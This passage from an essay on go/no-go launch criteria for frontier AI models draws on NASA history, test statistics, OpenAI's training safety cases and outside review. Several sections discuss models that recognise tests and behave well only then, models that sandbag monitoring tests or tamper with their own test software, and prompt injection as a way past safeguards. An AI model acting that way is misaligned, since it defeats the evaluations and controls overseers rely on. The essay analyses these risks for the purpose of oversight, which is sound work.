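The company has to choose the rule before it starts testing. If it runs 3,000 tasks, sees one failure and only then extends the test to 4,750, a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit passes about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The chance of at least one pass rises to 23 percent if the company makes five small changes that fix nothing and runs a new test after each one. The launch teams that collected weather data until they had an acceptable answer made the same mistake.

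Independence is hard to achieve. Suppose the 3,000 trials are really 50 scenarios, each run 60 times, and that results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of trials by:

1 + (60 - 1) × 0.1 = 6.9

The test is then equivalent to about 435 independent trials and supports a limit of only about 1 in 145. To get more evidence, the testers need more scenarios as well as more computing, and scenarios take people time to write.

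Even a properly tested rate of 1 in 1,000 would be poor for a popular model, because at a million tasks a day it would allow up to 1,000 serious unauthorised actions daily. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million would take about three million independent trials without a failure. Tests of a practical size can therefore justify only a small release.

### What false alarms cost

Every criterion sometimes stops a sound launch. If a company has 20 independent criteria and each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one stops a sound model is:

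1 - 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

To bring the chance of stopping a sound launch down to 5 percent, each of the twenty criteria would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.25 percent. The criterion on unauthorised actions would stop a good model 8 percent of the time. Twenty criteria with that rate would stop about four sound launches in five.

A false alarm before a release causes a delay, which is usually much less harmful than releasing a dangerous model. But if most alarms are false, managers will come to expect the next one to be false too, and will grant waivers routinely. This is a good reason to keep the list of criteria short. A company should also decide in advance on a second way to check each result, as Howard could check the valve position and pressures when the temperature sensors failed on STS-51-F. The second check should be able to confirm an alarm as well as rule it out.

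### Two rules for after release

A released model needs something like flight rules, with a response for each phase. For example, one rule might apply when somebody finds a repeatable way past the safeguards against the most dangerous requests. Another might apply when an alert suggests that the model is attacking a computer without permission and staff can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

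| Phase | A repeatable way past the safeguards | A possible unauthorised attack |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Switch off the affected ability | Stop every copy and preserve the records |
| Public access | Switch off the affected ability within an hour; withdraw the model if nobody has verified a repair within a day | Stop all tasks that use outside tools, but leave ordinary conversation available |
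| Public access, with hospitals or utilities depending on the model | The same, after moving those users to an older model | The same, with an older model taking over essential tasks |
| Weights published | Warn likely targets and publish ways to detect misuse | Warn likely targets and publish ways to detect the attack |

The problem in the last row has no real remedy, which is the best reason to demand more before publishing weights. The third row shows why a company should write these rules early. If it has already retired the older model, it may have to choose between leaving a dangerous model running and cutting off a hospital.

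The suspension of Fable 5 shows what happens without such a rule. According to Sexton, another company found a way past the model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in the model's earlier evaluations. The government did not explain why it later lifted the restrictions or what had made the model safe. Sexton doubts that officials would have treated a similar OpenAI model the same way. A rule written in advance could have specified which discoveries justify a suspension, who orders it and what evidence would be needed to lift it.

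### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI has gone furthest towards formal criteria for training. On 28 September 2026, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which would require structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which other safety-critical industries already use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

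According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the OpenAI team responsible for a training run must present a safety case explaining how it will train the model to behave, keep it contained and monitor it. A different employee then looks for flaws in the safety case, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent report, which the team must answer. The safety case goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Discovery of a security vulnerability that might invalidate the safety case triggers a plan for pausing every affected run.

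The dissent report is an improvement on the teleconference before the Challenger accident because somebody has the job of objecting, so raising a doubt does not depend on one person's courage. The plan for new discoveries addresses another problem with Challenger, where managers kept relying on a calculation about O-ring erosion after a flight had disproved it.

A company would do best to have both a safety case and commit criteria. A safety case can explain why 95 percent is good enough for the monitors, much like the reasons on NASA's form. But a long argument can also persuade people one step at a time, and a written limit is harder to argue away.

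The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold them all. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he adds that if a model attempts something forbidden, it should count as an incident even if the safeguards stop it. He is right, as the shuttle O-rings that eroded but still sealed showed.

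### Do the limits mean anything?

NASA's engineers could derive the redline for nitrogen from the size of a leak and the flow needed to dilute it. No comparable theory connects an AI model's test scores to the harm it will do. OpenAI writes that safety cases may not become as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseeable complexity.

A company can still derive a limit from the harm it is prepared to accept. If it expects 1,000 tasks a day and will accept no more than one serious unauthorised action a month, the limit has to be about 1 in 30,000, and the test needs about 90,000 independent trials. Choosing how much harm to accept requires judgement, as it did at NASA. Its lightning rules keep rockets five or ten miles from a thunderstorm, round numbers that did not come from an equation alone. The 31°F limit that applied to Challenger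 was much worse, because managers thought it had been tested. Writing the origin of each number on the form would at least let people judge how far to trust it.

The measurements are a harder problem. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes basing shared capability thresholds on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's values, because they come from its internal code, so the values would not be much use as a launch criterion.

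A more serious objection is that a model, unlike an O-ring, may behave differently when it recognises a test. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, clean trials are no evidence of how it will behave for a customer, whether there are 3,000 of them or 3 million. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model in July also showed that tests can miss failures simply because the tests don't resemble real use.

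If a model may have recognised a test, the best available response is to treat the result like a reading from a faulty gauge and count it as no result, not as a pass. OpenAI's guidelines move in this direction, since under them developers should track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which this blocks a run. Evaluators can also hide test tasks among real ones and void the obvious tests if the two sets of results differ greatly. But a sufficiently capable model could recognise the hidden tests too and give no sign of it. The criteria on monitoring and stopping are therefore more important than the criterion on unauthorised actions, although a model could also deliberately do badly in the monitoring test. Only the stopping drills don't depend on the model's good behaviour, provided the model can't reach the controls.

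### Gradual releases and competing companies

Companies often release a model in stages, for example to ten testers, then a thousand customers, then everyone. This helps with testing, because each careful expansion produces evidence from real use for the next one. The danger is that nobody ever has to explicitly decide to launch. Apollo's flights also proceeded in stages, and controllers specified the points at which they needed a decision. An AI company could hold a go/no-go poll at fixed numbers of users, or whenever it gives the model a new ability, such as access to outside tools.

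Competition is a harder objection to answer. If a careful company holds its model back and a careless one releases a similar model, the public may be no safer. A commit criterion cannot prevent this, but it can keep a company honest about why it is releasing a model. A rival's launch does not make the model's monitors work any better, so a company that wants to release anyway should have to record that its model failed the criterion and that it is proceeding for competitive reasons.

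Rivals also sometimes slow down. OpenAI says its halt to training in September 2026 came at "a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and, InfoCom reports, described the decision as independent of any safety incident. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a common standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. These are voluntary steps by a few companies, so they could end as soon as one company sees an advantage in leaving. A legal requirement would bind every company that sells in the same market, but not one that publishes model weights from another country.

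### Who outside the company could say no

Everyone in an AI company's poll may depend on the company for a salary and shares. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reported that months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned executives that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could come out on time. The reporters saw the messages, but the employees remained anonymous, and the report gives only part of the exchange.

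In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned that their dismissal could discourage others from speaking openly. The company replied that the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but an employee who believes the researchers may hesitate to say "no-go", even if their account is false.

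Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that several groups should each be able to veto risky releases, and that this would have prevented the Challenger launch, which the engineers could only advise against. He is probably right about Challenger. But Thiokol itself already had something close to a veto, since Hardy would not launch over its objection, and its managers gave that up when their customer was displeased. A lab that gives groups a veto therefore also has to make sure they can withstand the consequences of using it.

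NASA had the same weakness on the Shuttle, where nearly everyone in the poll worked for the agency or its contractors. Starliner was different because NASA did not build the capsule and could refuse to put its crew in it. The nearest equivalent for AI is an outside evaluator. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports.

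In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that they get less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The terms he quotes don't give the evaluators a vote on a release, so they could tell the public that a model should not have launched but couldn't stop the launch.

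Sexton argues that only mandatory review can fix this, because a company can leave a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes. He compares two possible reviewers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, could use classified information, but its budget is $15 million a year and he thinks it needs at least $100 million. A government agency might also take years over decisions that companies make in months, or come under pressure from the White House. Licensed private auditors could work faster and would be further from politics, but the companies they audit would pay them.

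The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, takes the second approach. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, much as NASA can abort a flight. The bill has no equivalent of NASA's launch poll because, as Sexton points out, it doesn't require anyone to decide before a release whether to block it.

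Companies' proposals have a related gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan for federal regulation described in detail how federal law would override state law, but said much less about thresholds, measurements and assessors. Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic released a plan for testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration.

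Narrowing the outside reviewer's power would reduce the risk of a political or commercial veto. The reviewer could be allowed to hold a release for a fixed number of days, but only by naming the written criterion the model has failed or the evidence that is missing. A public body would then have to confirm or lift the hold and give its reasons. Companies would know in advance what could stop a release, and an official could not hold one because of a grudge alone.

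### The "Moonshot Safety" essay

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* makes the comparison with spaceflight more directly than any of these proposals. It argues that Apollo moved fast because it was careful, and it treats Challenger as a warning about AI companies today. It claims that each Apollo mission had to meet its success criteria before the next could fly, and that "no milestone was redefined after the fact to accommodate schedule pressure".

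The history of Apollo 8 contradicts that claim, at least if read literally. NASA had planned to use the flight to test the lunar module in Earth orbit. In the summer of 1968 the lander was behind schedule, and George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, proposed sending the command module to the Moon without it. Reports that the Soviet Union was preparing its own flight around the Moon added to the pressure. Apollo 8 orbited the Moon that December, and Apollo 9 tested the lander in Earth orbit the following March. NASA also dropped a planned test of the lander in a higher Earth orbit. The essay lists lunar orbit before the lander's first flight with a crew but does not mention that NASA had changed the order.

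The change is partly defensible under the words "after the fact", because NASA changed the plan four months ahead and made its final decision only after Apollo 7 had tested the command module successfully in October. It did not declare that a failed test had passed. But the new plan was seriously risky because the crew had no lander to fall back on. The oxygen tank failure that Apollo 13's crew survived would have killed the crew of Apollo 8. So Apollo is a better example of changing a plan openly and early than of never changing one for the schedule.

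The essay also contrasts NASA, which stopped for 20 months after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, with a Soviet programme that "did not stop after their failures". NASA stopped flying crews during those months but launched three uncrewed Apollo missions. The Soviet Union also stopped flying crews, for 18 months, after a cosmonaut died on Soyuz 1 in April 1967. The two programmes must have ended differently for other reasons as well.

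Anthropic disclosed in its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6 that it had used the model, under time pressure, to debug the software that tested it. The essay compares this to Challenger and calls it normalization of deviance, because Anthropic documented the risk and released the model anyway. The parallel is weaker than the essay suggests. O-ring erosion was physical evidence that the seal was failing, whereas nobody has shown that Opus 4.6 tampered with its own tests. The problem looks more like a faulty instrument, since a model that can change its test software could make a bad result look good.

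For that reason, the most useful of the essay's six proposals is that no model should help build tests for itself, or for a model no more capable than itself, unless a separate team checks the affected software by other means. This rule could go unchanged into the test field of a commit criterion. The proposal for an independent body with power to halt a release fits the case for outside review. The proposed minimum of 60 business days is harder to judge, because the essay doesn't show what evaluators would find in the extra 40 days.

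Willison (2025) recommends an essay by Johann Rehberger that draws on the same accidents and applies normalization of deviance to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The flaw keeps appearing, and companies keep using the models because it has not yet caused a famous disaster. This makes prompt injection a closer parallel to the O-rings than the Opus 4.6 case is.

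Pike (2025), in *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster*, argues that NASA changed its approach to safety only after a disaster. The later loss of Columbia suggests that even a change made after a disaster may not last. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, thinks AI companies should work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he considers the companies' culture a bigger problem than any missing rule, and doubts that new regulation would be enough. The Starliner investigation partly supports him, since people kept quiet in a programme that had plenty of rules. But a written limit helps most in a company where people keep quiet, because an employee who reports that a model is outside the limit doesn't also have to argue that the limit should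 exist.
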